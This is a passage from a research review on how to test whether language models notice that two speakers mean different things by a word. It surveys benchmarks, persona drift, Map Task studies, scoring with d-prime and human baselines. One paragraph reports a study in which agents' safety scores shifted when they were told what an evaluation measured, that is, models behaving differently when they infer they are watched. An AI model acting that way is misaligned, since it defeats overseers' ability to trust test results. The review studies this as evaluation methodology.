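Wu and Xiao similarly checked their multiple-choice questions for answer options that stood out because they shared words with a definition. Only 180 of the 761 questions on their designed vocabulary passed for all three kinds of definition they tested. Without a definition, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 61.7% of those 180 correctly, compared with 69.9% of the full set, so shared wording may have made some of the other questions easier. Giving the model the source's definition still raised its accuracy on the 180 to 91.1%, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from matching words.

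Famous examples also cause a problem, because a model trained on text about William James's squirrel can call the dispute verbal from memory. Researchers at Caltech raise the same concern about their tests of how nine models label toxic comments. A good score might mean only that the comments were in the model's training data.

New names and numbers help, but a stronger check is to change a famous case so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose two campers both take "going round" the squirrel to mean passing its front, right side, back and left side. One thinks the squirrel sat still while the man walked round the tree, and the other thinks it kept turning to face him. Like James's party, they will disagree about whether he went round the squirrel, but only because they disagree about what the squirrel did. A model that still gives James's answer is repeating the answer to the original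 story instead of analysing this dispute.

### Whether the speakers keep to their definitions

Even if nothing leaks, a model playing a teacher may drift back to the usual meaning of a word, or to the other teacher's. This was common in older models. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) told 19 models to use new values for constants such as π or new sizes for units such as the minute, and found that many answers still relied on the old ones. Slips became more common as the questions became harder. On multiple-choice questions about 15 constants with absurd new values, Llama 3 405B never fell back on the old value when asked for a first digit, but it did so for 2 of the 15 when it had to do a short calculation and for 8 when it had to reason through several steps. One of the hardest questions was to find the Earth's surface area, which requires π even though the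 question does not mention it.

GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on Wu and Xiao's redefinition items suggests that the best recent models rarely make this mistake when they answer a single question. A dispute is harder because the other speaker keeps using the word differently. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, to treat one word as another, then added a single sentence before testing it, for 870 pairs of words. When the instruction was that "letter" means mouse, adding a sentence such as "The letter eats crumbs" barely changed the instruction's effect, but adding an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer "mouse" again.

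In the teachers' dispute, nearly everything the second teacher says about the best student is evidence against the first teacher's definition. Using two familiar meanings reduces the risk of slips, but they are still likely to be more common in a dispute than in a list of separate questions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study by Baltaji and colleagues in which telling models to debate made them less consistent in their assigned characters.

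A model can also drift from its assigned role over a long conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, judge models that could not see the instructions rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end.

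Repeating the full description of the student three times left the final rating at 13.2. In the best method, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the early turns and wrote a specific correction, which left the rating at 18.9. Timing the repetitions by how far the model had drifted was not clearly better overall than a fixed schedule.

A definition is more precise than a set of symptoms and may be easier to keep to, but nobody seems to have measured this in a dispute. The designer can easily repeat each teacher's brief before every turn without showing it to the other. The specific correction is also easier here than it was for Leins and colleagues, because a program can check each verdict against the mark sheet and prompt for a new line if they don't match.

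Another check is to question the speakers privately. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking a simulated speaker the same questions before the conversation and again at turn *t*. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, E, that represents its meaning, and the drift is

1 − cos(E(first answer), E(answer at turn t))

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. This suits personalities better than definitions. "The highest average" and "the most As" are both short phrases about marks, so a teacher who switched from one to the other might get a low drift score.

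A more reliable check would be to ask each teacher to name the best student in five new classes where the two definitions pick different students. Each teacher would answer in a separate copy of the conversation that would be hidden from the other. A teacher who had switched definitions would get all five wrong, and one choosing at random between the two candidates would get all five right about 3% of the time.

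Private questions can miss a slip, though. Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that models stay in character when asked about it directly, even while their behaviour drifts in open conversation. In IoA-Suite, the model that plays the participants gave its most common answer to a multiple-choice question about 97% of the time over five attempts. This shows that its answers are stable, but not that it would keep to the same meaning while arguing, so the designer also has to check what the teachers say in the dialogue.

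A program can check verdicts but not reasons, so a judge model may have to decide whether a teacher's argument fits the definition. The judge should be given the brief and should not be asked whether the definition is correct in general. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models definitions from an international standard, some of them altered. Most of the models caught the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often accepted definitions even after noticing a problem with them.

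Asking a model several times also doesn't make up for a missing definition. When Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

People should therefore check at least a sample of the dialogues without knowing the intended diagnosis. In Wu and Xiao's study, one author answered 27 of the questions without seeing the stored answers, and on later review classed 14 as invalid or insufficiently supported by the source. Most of the 27 were questions on which two screening models had disagreed, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate for the full set, but the method would work for dialogues too. A reader would write down what the teachers disagree about before seeing the briefs. If careful readers call a supposedly verbal dispute substantive, the designer should look for a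 fault in the dialogue before marking a model wrong for giving the same answer.

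## Tasks in which each party holds different information

A designer can give two speakers different facts, rather than rival definitions, and let them talk. Nobody then has to write their lines or check that they have stayed in character. The best-studied example is the Map Task, which Anne Anderson and colleagues described in 1991. The case of the two parked vans comes from this task. The Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) in Edinburgh released the recordings in 1992.

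### The Map Task

One person, the giver, must describe the route on her map well enough for the other, the follower, to draw it on his. Both maps show where the route starts, but only the giver's shows where it ends. The landmarks are small drawings with printed names, and some differ between the maps. The experimenters told each pair at the start that the maps were not identical, but left them to discover how.

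The designers wanted the advantages of both natural and scripted speech. HCRC explains that recorded conversation may contain too few examples of whatever a linguist wants to study, while a script lacks spontaneity. Differences between the maps make certain difficulties likely, but the speakers choose their own words. Sixty-four Glasgow undergraduates each had four conversations, two as giver and two as follower, which produced 128 dialogues. The researchers score each pair by laying a one-centimetre grid over the maps and counting the squares between the two routes.

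That score measures how far a pair went wrong, but not which phrase misled them. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li and colleagues filled this gap by recording what the speaker meant and what the hearer understood each time someone mentioned a landmark. The corpus originally labelled landmarks by name, so two parked vans shared one label, while a single landmark called both "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs" had two. Li and colleagues relabelled every landmark by both name and position.

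GPT-5 then worked through 13,077 expressions. For each one it recorded the landmark the speaker meant and answered up to five yes-or-no questions in a fixed order:

- Is the speaker only asking whether such a landmark exists?
- Does the conversation show how the hearer took the phrase?
- Did the hearer follow it without asking for a repeat?
- Did the hearer connect it to a particular landmark?
- Did the hearer have to imagine that landmark, because it is missing from his or her own map?

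If the hearer had connected the phrase to a landmark, GPT-5 also recorded which one. The two people had the same landmark in mind for 72.1% of expressions. Another 26.0% were "pending", which usually means the hearer had not yet settled on a landmark. In the remaining 1.8%, or 239 cases, the hearer had settled on the wrong one.

### One name for two things

Misunderstandings were far more common for some kinds of landmark than for others.

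| Landmark | Expressions | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical on both maps | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Same landmark, different names ("old mill", "mill wheel") | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Two with the same name on the giver's map, one on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

Landmarks with a duplicate account for 7% of the expressions but nearly half of the misunderstandings. One name for two things misled people more than eight times as often as two names for one thing. A follower who hears "old mill" and finds only a mill wheel can point out the mismatch, but one who hears "the parked van" and sees a parked van has no reason to ask anything, even if his partner means a different one. Pairs mentioned landmarks with two names 10.7 times per conversation on average, against 8.2 times for identical ones, so the different names seem to have slowed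 pairs down rather than confused them.

Two features of the study widen the gap. At first, GPT-5's labels put the overall rate of misunderstanding at 7.07%, because pairs such as a giver's "old mill" and a follower's "mill wheel" counted as different landmarks. Li and colleagues then treated such pairs as the same landmark, which moved 685 expressions from misunderstood to aligned. That was reasonable, since the two drawings are in the same place and the speakers usually soon agreed that they matched, but the 1.4% depends on it. The second feature is the placement of the duplicates. The follower's only copy is always the one further from the route, so the landmark he can see is usually the wrong one. If he had the nearer copy instead, the rate would probably have been lower.

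A researcher checked the labels on 504 expressions by hand and found at least one mistake in 28 of them (5.6%). That error rate makes the difference between 0.2% and 1.4% hard to trust, although the much higher rate for duplicates is probably real. Similar names caused many of the other misunderstandings, which also fits the pattern. On one map, people often confused "white mountain" with "slate mountain".

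A name that fits two things can cause confusion each time it comes up, even after the speakers have cleared it up once. One giver had two vast meadows on her map and mentioned the lower one. The follower, who had only the upper one, asked whether she meant a vast meadow, and she said yes. He then described his as just below the blacksmith's, and she accepted that, so for a while both were talking about the upper meadow. When she later mentioned a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, he could not find it.

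For a test of verbal disputes, these results suggest a control case in which the teachers use different words to mean the same thing. The first teacher could say "best student" and the second "top of the class", with both meaning the student with the highest average. A model that reports a difference in meaning there is reacting to the wording. In the planted dispute, both teachers say "best student" but mean different things, and the wording doesn't reveal the difference.

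### Judging from one map or both

In one dialogue, the giver mistook the finish for the start and gave directions in inches and degrees, so the pair misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 missed this, possibly because it could see both maps while it labelled the dialogues. Li and colleagues suspect that a model that sees both maps overestimates how much each person knows and treats contradictions between them as noise.

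Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, tested whether models do better with one map than with both. They chose 200 expressions from the annotated dialogues. Half were hard cases involving a duplicated landmark. The hearer had misunderstood 43 of these and could not connect the other 57 to any landmark. The remaining 100 expressions were controls, in which both people had the same landmark in mind. Three models read each dialogue up to the chosen expression. With both maps, the task was to determine whether the giver and follower were referring to the same landmark. With only the giver's map, it was to determine whether the expression was "underspecified", meaning it did not pick out one landmark. With only the follower's map, it was to determine whether the giver's description conflicted with that map.

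| Model | F1, giver's map | F1, both maps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.6% | about 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 95.5% | about 37% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90.3% | about 43% |

These scores are very poor, since a program that reported a mismatch for all 200 expressions would have had an F1 of 35% on the question about both maps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that having the right perspective matters more than having every perspective. On their account, the giver's map makes the two vans obvious, while a second map surrounds them with other differences. The models' stated reasons offer some support for this account. When GPT-5 and Qwen3.6 missed a misunderstanding, they often listed the giver's two landmarks but still concluded that the speakers agreed.

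But the two columns measure different things. A model only has to notice that the giver's map has two vans to answer the question about that map, but it has to work out what each person has in mind to answer the question about both maps. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged in their conference slides in August 2026 that the task with the giver's map is simpler, and reported a further experiment in which Qwen3.6 answered the same question with each set of maps.

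| Question | Giver's map | Follower's map | Both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they mean the same landmark? | 41.3% | 11.3% | 37.0% |
| Is the expression underspecified? | 95.0% | 16.7% | 62.6% |

When asked whether the speakers meant the same landmark, the model did only 4 percentage points better with the giver's map alone than with both maps, compared with a gap of nearly 60 in the original comparison. The change of question therefore explains most of the original result for this model. Adding the follower's map did hurt performance on the other question, which suggests that the extra map distracts the model somewhat. However, the meaning of "underspecified" in that question is less clear when a phrase fits two landmarks on one map and one on the other.

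The answer key also lowered the scores with both maps. It marked the 57 unconnected expressions as free of mismatch because nobody had misunderstood anything. But if the follower has not found any van, "no" is a sensible answer to whether the two people are referring to the same one. Qwen3.6 gave the equivalent of that answer for about 50 of the 57. Counting those answers as correct would raise its F1 with both maps from 37% to about 82%. Qwen3.6 still missed about half of the 43 true misunderstandings, and GPT-5 missed about two-thirds.

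*Seeing Is Not Sharing* offers a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues always asked the model whether the two people had the same landmark in mind, regardless of which maps it saw, and counted "no" as correct when the hearer had not settled on a landmark. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which is much smaller than GPT-5. They scored it by averaging its F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" cases.

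| What the model saw | Average F1 | Share of the 239 misunderstandings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 59.1% | 47.3% |
| Dialogue and giver's map | 66.9% | 37.2% |
| Dialogue and follower's map | 65.0% | 25.5% |
| Dialogue and both maps | 67.1% | 45.6% |

Here the model did about as well overall with both maps as with one, and better on misunderstandings. But neither one map nor both made it better at catching misunderstandings than the dialogue alone. With both maps, the model answered "yes" 72.7% of the time, up from 51.5% without them. A written description of the maps had a similar effect, so the pictures themselves were not the cause. The model seems to have taken a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the speakers had already agreed on it. Qwen3-VL-4B, by contrast, said "yes" less often when it had the maps.

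A model can also look at the two maps separately. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues had models work out what an expression referred to from the giver's map alone, then from the follower's map alone, and reported a mismatch whenever the two answers differed. The 200 expressions included 13 mismatches that the speakers soon repaired. This method caught all 13 with both GPT-5 and Gemma-4-31B. When the models looked at both maps together, GPT-5 caught 12 and Gemma-4-31B caught 5. The published score does not count false alarms, so a method that reported a mismatch for every expression would have scored just as well.

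The same method would be easy to try on the teachers. A model could predict which student the first teacher would name in a new class, using only what she has said. It could then do the same for the second teacher and compare the two answers. Nobody appears to have tried this on a verbal dispute.

These experiments also bear on what a designer should show the tested model. The private material that helped GPT-5.4 in IoA-Suite states what each person means, whereas a map shows only what a person could mean. If the model sees the teachers' mark sheets but not their definitions, the sheets will probably work more like maps. The model might even conclude from two identical sheets that the teachers understand each other.

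### OneCommon

In the Map Task, a designer creates the mismatches by duplicating, renaming or removing landmarks. *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) introduced OneCommon, a task in which the mismatches arise by chance. Two players each see seven dots of random size, shade and position, but they have only four, five or six dots in common. After exchanging typed messages, each player selects a dot, and the pair wins if both select the same one. Across 6,760 dialogues, pairs won 66% of the time with four shared dots, 77% with five and 87% with six.

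The dots have no printed names, so the players have to describe them. They often call the darkest dot they can see "black", even if it is grey. Since each player sees a different set, they can use the same word for different dots. Both are following the same rule and would agree at once if they could see the same dots, even though this looks like a difference in meaning.

Winning is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Players prefer dots that stand out, and chose the darker ones 62.7% of the time. A simple model that saw one player's dots but none of the conversation guessed that player's choice about 32% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Some pairs may therefore have won without understanding each other, just as two teachers with different definitions can both name Betty.

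In *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding* (2019), the same researchers had at least three people judge which dots a speaker meant by each expression. Any two judges chose exactly the same dots 86.9% of the time. The judgements cover only what the speaker meant, and only in the 5,191 dialogues that the players won, so they do not give a rate of misunderstanding comparable with the Map Task's. Zhu and colleagues compare the two anyway, giving failure rates of 56% for OneCommon and 1.8% for the Map Task. The original figures imply that 23% of OneCommon games failed, and in any case losing a game is different from misunderstanding a phrase.

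Models can play such games themselves instead of judging other people's conversations. In *PARLEY* (2026), pairs of GPT-4o, by now a very old model, succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations. Their success rate was 80% when they had to compare two scenes, but 34% when one had to describe an abstract shape that the other could not see. HiddenBench divides the facts needed for a decision among several models. Playing these games well is a different skill from diagnosing a dispute in a finished transcript, because a player can ask a question when something seems wrong.

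### What separates a hidden van from a rival definition

In both the parked vans example and the best student example, two people take the same words to refer to different things, and their conversation may not reveal it. If a model can't detect that two people mean different vans, there is little reason to expect it to detect that they are using different definitions of a word.

The main thing missing from the Map Task is a difference in word meaning, since both players mean the same thing by "parked van". The teachers' class would have the same problem as the map if it had two girls called Betty and the second teacher knew only one of them. The teachers might then contradict each other about "Betty", but using her surname would resolve that, whereas it wouldn't resolve a disagreement over what "best student" means.

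The players are also cooperating rather than arguing. They want the same outcome, know that their maps differ, and gain nothing by refusing to agree. A model could learn to find their misunderstandings by looking for hesitation or sudden corrections, but those clues would be of little use in a quarrel, where people correct each other constantly.

Finally, "the parked van" refers to one object on one occasion, while a claim about what makes someone the best student applies to every class, including those the teachers have never discussed. "Free will" is more general still. Unlike finding the right van, diagnosing a dispute over a general term requires a model to work out each party's rule for using the term from a few examples, then say where the two rules give different answers.

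A small change to the Map Task would make it more suitable for studying verbal disputes. Both players could have the same map but different keys, one defining "forest" as any group of trees and the other as trees too dense to walk through. If the giver said to keep out of the forest, the follower might avoid the wrong trees, and the experimenter could still use the grid to measure the error. Afterwards, the experimenter could show both players the same finished route, running through a few scattered trees, and ask whether it crosses a forest. One would say yes and the other no, despite having identical maps. This would be a verbal dispute in the players' own words, with a known cause. For a control in which the dispute is substantive, the players could share a key but have maps that show different numbers of trees. This version is only a proposal, but it would avoid much of the scripting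 that the teachers' dialogues require.

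## Measuring whether a model notices the mismatch

Noticing that the two teachers mean different things by "best student" is the simplest of the three abilities to test, but the result depends heavily on the test's design. A model that spots the mismatch when asked about it may leave it out when summarising the argument.

### Observer, participant or mediator

An observer reads the finished dialogue. It sees both sides of the argument and has no stake in it, but it can't ask the teachers anything. This role is the easiest to score because every model reads the same text.

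A participant plays one of the teachers. A model playing the first teacher knows that she judges "best" by the average, and has to work out from the second teacher's remarks that he does not. It may miss this and just conclude that he is wrong. The designer can count the model as having noticed the mismatch if it asks what he means by "best", and can record how many turns that took. The model's brief must not forbid the question, so the rules that keep scripted teachers arguing don't apply.

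A model acting as mediator joins while the teachers are still talking. It can test a suspected mismatch by, for instance, asking the second teacher whether Betty would still be the best student if one of her three As turned out to be a B. This role measures whether the model chooses to step in and whether it asks something useful. Scores are harder to compare because each conversation develops differently after the first question.

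### Asking outright, offering a list or saying nothing

The designer can ask the model outright whether the teachers are using a word in different senses. This measures whether the model can find a mismatch when told to look for one, but the question itself suggests that one exists.

Some models also tend to answer "yes" whatever the subject. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models in German whether political parties held certain positions. GPT-4o answered correctly 89.5% of the time when the right answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". Mistral-7B's figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. Llama-3-8B showed little difference, but was close to guessing on both. All three models are old, and newer ones may lean less towards "yes". A designer can check for this by also asking the reverse question, "Do the teachers use all their words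 in the same way?" A model that says "yes" to both versions about the same dialogue is agreeing with the question.

Asking the model to choose from a list of diagnoses avoids this problem. The options are a verbal dispute, a substantive dispute, a partly verbal dispute, verbal agreement and no dispute, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model's answers also show which cases it confuses, whereas a yes-or-no question about word senses has the same correct answer for a verbal dispute and a partly verbal one. But the model can learn from the list that a dispute can be about a word, which is a large hint.

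Models also find long lists of similar labels hard to apply. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave several models whole debates between AI agents and asked them to label what had gone wrong. The models could sometimes recognise broad categories but did badly on the more specific ones.

The third option is to give the model an ordinary task and see whether it raises the mismatch unprompted. The designer might ask for a summary of the teachers' discussion, or ask which teacher is right. This option is closest to how people use models, but a model that doesn't mention the mismatch may still have noticed it.

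Lachenmaier and colleagues found a gap of this kind. They tested political facts both with direct questions and with loaded ones, such as whether voters had discovered that a party supported a policy it actually opposed. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in only 38.1% of its replies to the loaded questions and went along with it in 41.4%. The rest were unclear. Not knowing the facts explains only part of this. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the false assumption on all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions. In the teachers' case, a loaded question would be "Which of them has misread the marks?", which falsely assumes that one of them has.

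A designer can run the same dialogues in all three ways, using a fresh session each time. If a model found 90% of the mismatches when asked outright but mentioned only 30% unprompted, its main weakness would be failing to mention mismatches it can detect. The designer also needs a rule for vague replies. "It depends what you mean by best" should not count as noticing the mismatch unless the model adds that the teachers mean different things, since a model could give the vague reply to any argument.

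Even without prompting, models may flag the mismatch more often in a test than in real use, because they often suspect that they are being tested and may guess what the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their safety scores, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed the scores substantially. Tests can also make models look worse than they are in use, as all six models in that study did worse in tests than in comparable real use.

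### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a test has 100 verbal disputes and 100 substantive ones as controls. Model A reports a mismatch in 80 of the verbal disputes and 40 of the controls. Model B reports a mismatch in 60 of the verbal disputes and 5 of the controls. Model A looks better on the verbal disputes alone, but both models have an F1 score of 73%.

Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say "yes". It combines recall, which psychologists call the hit rate, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of controls in which the model reports a mismatch:

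d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84, and 40% becomes about −0.25.

Model A: 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1

Model B: 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9

The idea behind the formula is that each dialogue gives the model some amount of evidence for a mismatch, and the model reports one when the evidence passes a threshold. The measure d′ is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average evidence in verbal disputes and in controls. A model that cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ the same. Model B would find about 95% of the mismatches if it lowered its threshold until it had model A's false-alarm rate of 40%, while model A would find only about 29% if it raised its threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to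 5%.

These predictions assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. A designer can test that by asking the model for a confidence rating with each answer and calculating d′ at several cut-offs. The formula gives no finite d′ if a model has no false alarms or no misses, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total.

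How far anyone can trust a report also depends on how common verbal disputes are. If a share p of disputes are verbal, then

precision = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

In the test, p, the share of disputes that are verbal, is 50%. Suppose that outside the test it is only 10%, an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one. Among 1,000 disputes, model A would correctly report 80 of the 100 verbal ones but also raise 360 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, would be only 18%. Model B would correctly report 60 and raise 45 false alarms, for a precision of 57%.

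| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (95% range) | 80% (71–87%) | 60% (50–69%) |
| False-alarm rate (95% range) | 40% (31–50%) | 5% (2–11%) |
| F1 in the test | 73% | 73% |
| d′ (95% range) | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | 1.9 (1.4–2.4) |
| Precision in the test | 67% | 92% |
| Precision if one dispute in ten is verbal | 18% | 57% |

With 100 cases of each kind, the margins of error are wide. The difference in d′ between the models is 0.8, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 1.4, so model B is probably better, but perhaps not by much. Model B's precision is even less certain because the estimate is based on only five false alarms. If one case in ten contains a mismatch and the hit rate stays at 60%, precision would be about 76% with a true false-alarm rate of 2%, but about 37% with a rate of 11%. With 1,000 controls and 50 false alarms, the range would narrow to about 51–64%. Adding control cases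 may therefore be more useful than adding planted ones.

The calculation treats every dialogue as independent. If the designer makes 100 dialogues by writing ten versions of each of ten arguments, the true margins of error will be wider. The designer should also report a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of control, since arguments about a mark will probably cause more false alarms than conversations without a dispute.

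Pitre and colleagues' study shows how a high hit rate can mislead. They tried to predict when a group of agents was about to agree on an answer too early, which happened in 134 of 304 debates. A rule that gave a warning whenever the agents' answers differed caught 97% of these cases. But only 45% of its warnings were right, barely more than the 44% that would be right if it warned about every debate. The rule must also have given a warning in more than nine in ten of the debates without the problem. A model that reported a verbal dispute whenever two people disagreed would raise false alarms in the same way.

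### Misunderstandings in Ubuntu chat logs

Planted cases don't show how well models handle misunderstandings that nobody designed. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations from a chat channel where volunteers help people with Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Three computer science students marked each place where the conversation ran into trouble because the two people had different ideas about what they both understood. In one case, a helper wrongly assumed that a user knew how to type a basic command. Most of these cases involve missing knowledge rather than different meanings, but to notice either kind of problem, a reader has to track what each person takes for granted.

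The students found 266 such places, while GPT-4o reported 495. GPT-4o found 71% of the places the students had marked, but only 40% of its reports matched one. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B reported 1,282 places and found 82% of the students' places, but only 18% of its reports matched one. When Sarkar and colleagues asked only whether a conversation contained a problem anywhere, GPT-4o's agreement with the students was still modest, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

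When given explanations of the technical terms, GPT-4o did worse if nobody in the conversation said that something was wrong. A speaker had explicitly asked for clarification in 77% of the cases the model found and 65% of those it missed. If it found about 65% of cases overall, as it did in the full set, then it found roughly 69% of the cases with a request and 55% of those without. It also tended to miss problems that came later in a conversation.

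One of the missed cases involved a phrase with two readings. A helper told the user he could check a connection with a program called nmap. The user replied "how about nmap?", meaning "how do I use it?", but the helper took this as a suggestion and answered that he had already mentioned nmap. The user then had to explain what he meant, which the teachers never do for each other.

The students' disagreements make GPT-4o's score hard to interpret. GPT-4o's F1 against the students' labels was 51%. When Sarkar and colleagues scored pairs of students against each other in the same way, the F1 was 66%, 48% and 44%, so GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as some of them agreed with each other. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real problems that the students overlooked. If the mismatches were planted, the designer would know which alarms were false.

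### Mismatches between AI agents

AI agents can misunderstand each other as well. Pitre and colleagues examined 3,211 debates in which groups of models discussed a problem for more than one round and ended with the wrong answer. The problems included exam questions, programming and finance. In 98 of the debates, or about 3%, the agents had different interpretations of the task, the question, its terms or the kind of answer it needed. The agents agreed too early in 60%.

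The 3% figure covers different readings of a question as well as of a word, and it comes only from failed debates between open-weight models, many of them small, so it is not a rate for verbal disputes. It may also be too low, because the labels were based on summaries written by GPT-5.4-nano, and a mismatch that left no trace in the debate would not have appeared in them. Interpretation mismatches were among the easier errors for the agents to correct, but that applies only to the mismatches that were detected.

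The count also depends on the instructions. Pitre and colleagues had the labelling model list any errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcome, and it found some kind of communication problem in 34.6% of them. It found one in 18.4% of comparable failed debates, where its instructions had focused on explaining the failure. Pitre and colleagues think the open-ended instructions led the model to report more minor problems. A designer comparing two models therefore needs to give them identical instructions.

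Some of these debates had a moderator or supervisor, a role close to the mediator's. Weak oversight was among the problems in 348 of the failed debates, such as not asking the right follow-up questions or not directing the agents to an unresolved issue. This count does not show how often supervisors fail, because many debates had no active supervisor, but it does suggest that a model in charge of a discussion may not ask what somebody means.

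### When people and models ask for clarification

A question is the natural sign that a participant has noticed the mismatch, but people often let an unclear phrase pass. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person, the architect, tells another, the builder, how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. Experts had marked 16 places where a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing. The builders asked about none of them. They usually guessed, built something and then asked "like that?" They did ask when an instruction left out something they needed, such as the colour of the blocks.

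Guessing makes sense when the architect can see a mistake and correct it. In one conversation, the architect told the builder to put blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder chose the wrong one, the architect said "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed it. The teachers get no such feedback, because nothing they do shows that they have misunderstood each other.

Madge and colleagues then gave several models the same conversations up to the points where a question might be useful. Llama 3.3 70B asked about 5 of the 16 ambiguous phrases, more than any other model. But the instructions for the builder's role told the model to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, so these questions were hardly spontaneous. Llama 3.3 70B also asked 383 questions in total, and the study lists 440 points that might prompt one, so it seems to have asked one at the majority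 of these points and still missed most of the ambiguous phrases. Telling an older model, Llama 2 13B, to think step by step raised its total number of questions from 276 to 303, and adding a worked example raised it to 327.

Models have tended to ask less than people do when not prompted to ask. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues, in which model-written dialogue was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to include the moves people use to establish mutual understanding.

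Counting all of a model's questions is therefore a poor way to measure whether it notices the mismatch. It would be better to count only questions whose answers could reveal the two definitions, such as "What makes someone the best student?" but not "Are you sure about Betty's marks?" The designer should also count how often the model asks such questions in the control cases, though asking once about a key term does little harm there. When the model plays the participant, a false alarm may take only a few seconds.

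### How well people notice

Model B misses 40% of planted mismatches, but people miss a lot too. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by text for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. The software secretly connected each student four times, for 30 seconds, to someone from another pair who was discussing a different cartoon. Twenty students and professors who heard this scenario beforehand all expected people to notice.

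Afterwards, each student said whether the conversation had been crossed with another. Galantucci and Roberts left out six people whose answers were inconsistent. In crossed conversations, 11 of 19 students said "yes" when the task was to find colour differences between their copies of the cartoon, and 10 of 15 did when it was to discuss whom they would like to spend a day with. In uncrossed conversations, 4 of 10 said "yes" in the first task and 2 of 10 in the second. The students had read in the question that half of all participants were in the crossed group, which probably made them more suspicious.

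If the six are put back to match the uncrossed groups, 26 of 40 people said "yes" with crossings and 6 of 20 said it without. The hit rate is then 65%, the false-alarm rate is 30%, and d′ is about 0.9, slightly below model A's. With so few people, the true d′ could be from about 0.2 to 1.6.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. In one version of the experiment in *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016), the software replaced a message with one that did not fit, such as a remark about Oprah Winfrey when she was not among the people in the picture. In another version, the fake message gave the sender the wrong gender. Among those who said their conversation contained a fake message, 17% in the Oprah version and 24% in the gender version could not find it in the transcript.

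In a face-to-face version, an actor said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in the middle of a conversation. Of 30 people, 10 reported hearing a nonsensical sentence, and only one of those ten could pick it out of a list of 21. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the other nine had forgotten it. Those nine may instead have been guessing, since a similar share of people in the uncrossed chats said "yes" when nothing had happened. However, the ten were fairly confident, averaging 7.7 out of 10. A designer can guard against lucky guesses from models by asking them to point to the lines that show the mismatch.

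People did much better as observers. Four judges read transcripts of the crossed chats and recognised 35 out of 40 (88%). But they knew beforehand what to look for, whereas the students heard about the crossings only after their conversations. A model given a transcript and asked about mismatches is in the judges' position, so comparing it with the students would make it look better than it is.

The fairest baseline would come from people who read the teachers' dialogues and answer the same questions as the model. Nobody appears to have collected this baseline for planted verbal disputes. People may well do worse on these disputes than on crossed chats, because each of the teachers' remarks is a sensible reply to the one before.

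## Measuring whether the model finds the term responsible

A model can correctly detect that the two teachers are talking past each other but identify the wrong word as the cause. It might attribute the dispute to "class" when the teachers differ only in what they mean by "best student". A test that scored only whether the model detected the misunderstanding would count this as a success, but a teacher who followed the model's advice would clarify the wrong word and go on arguing.

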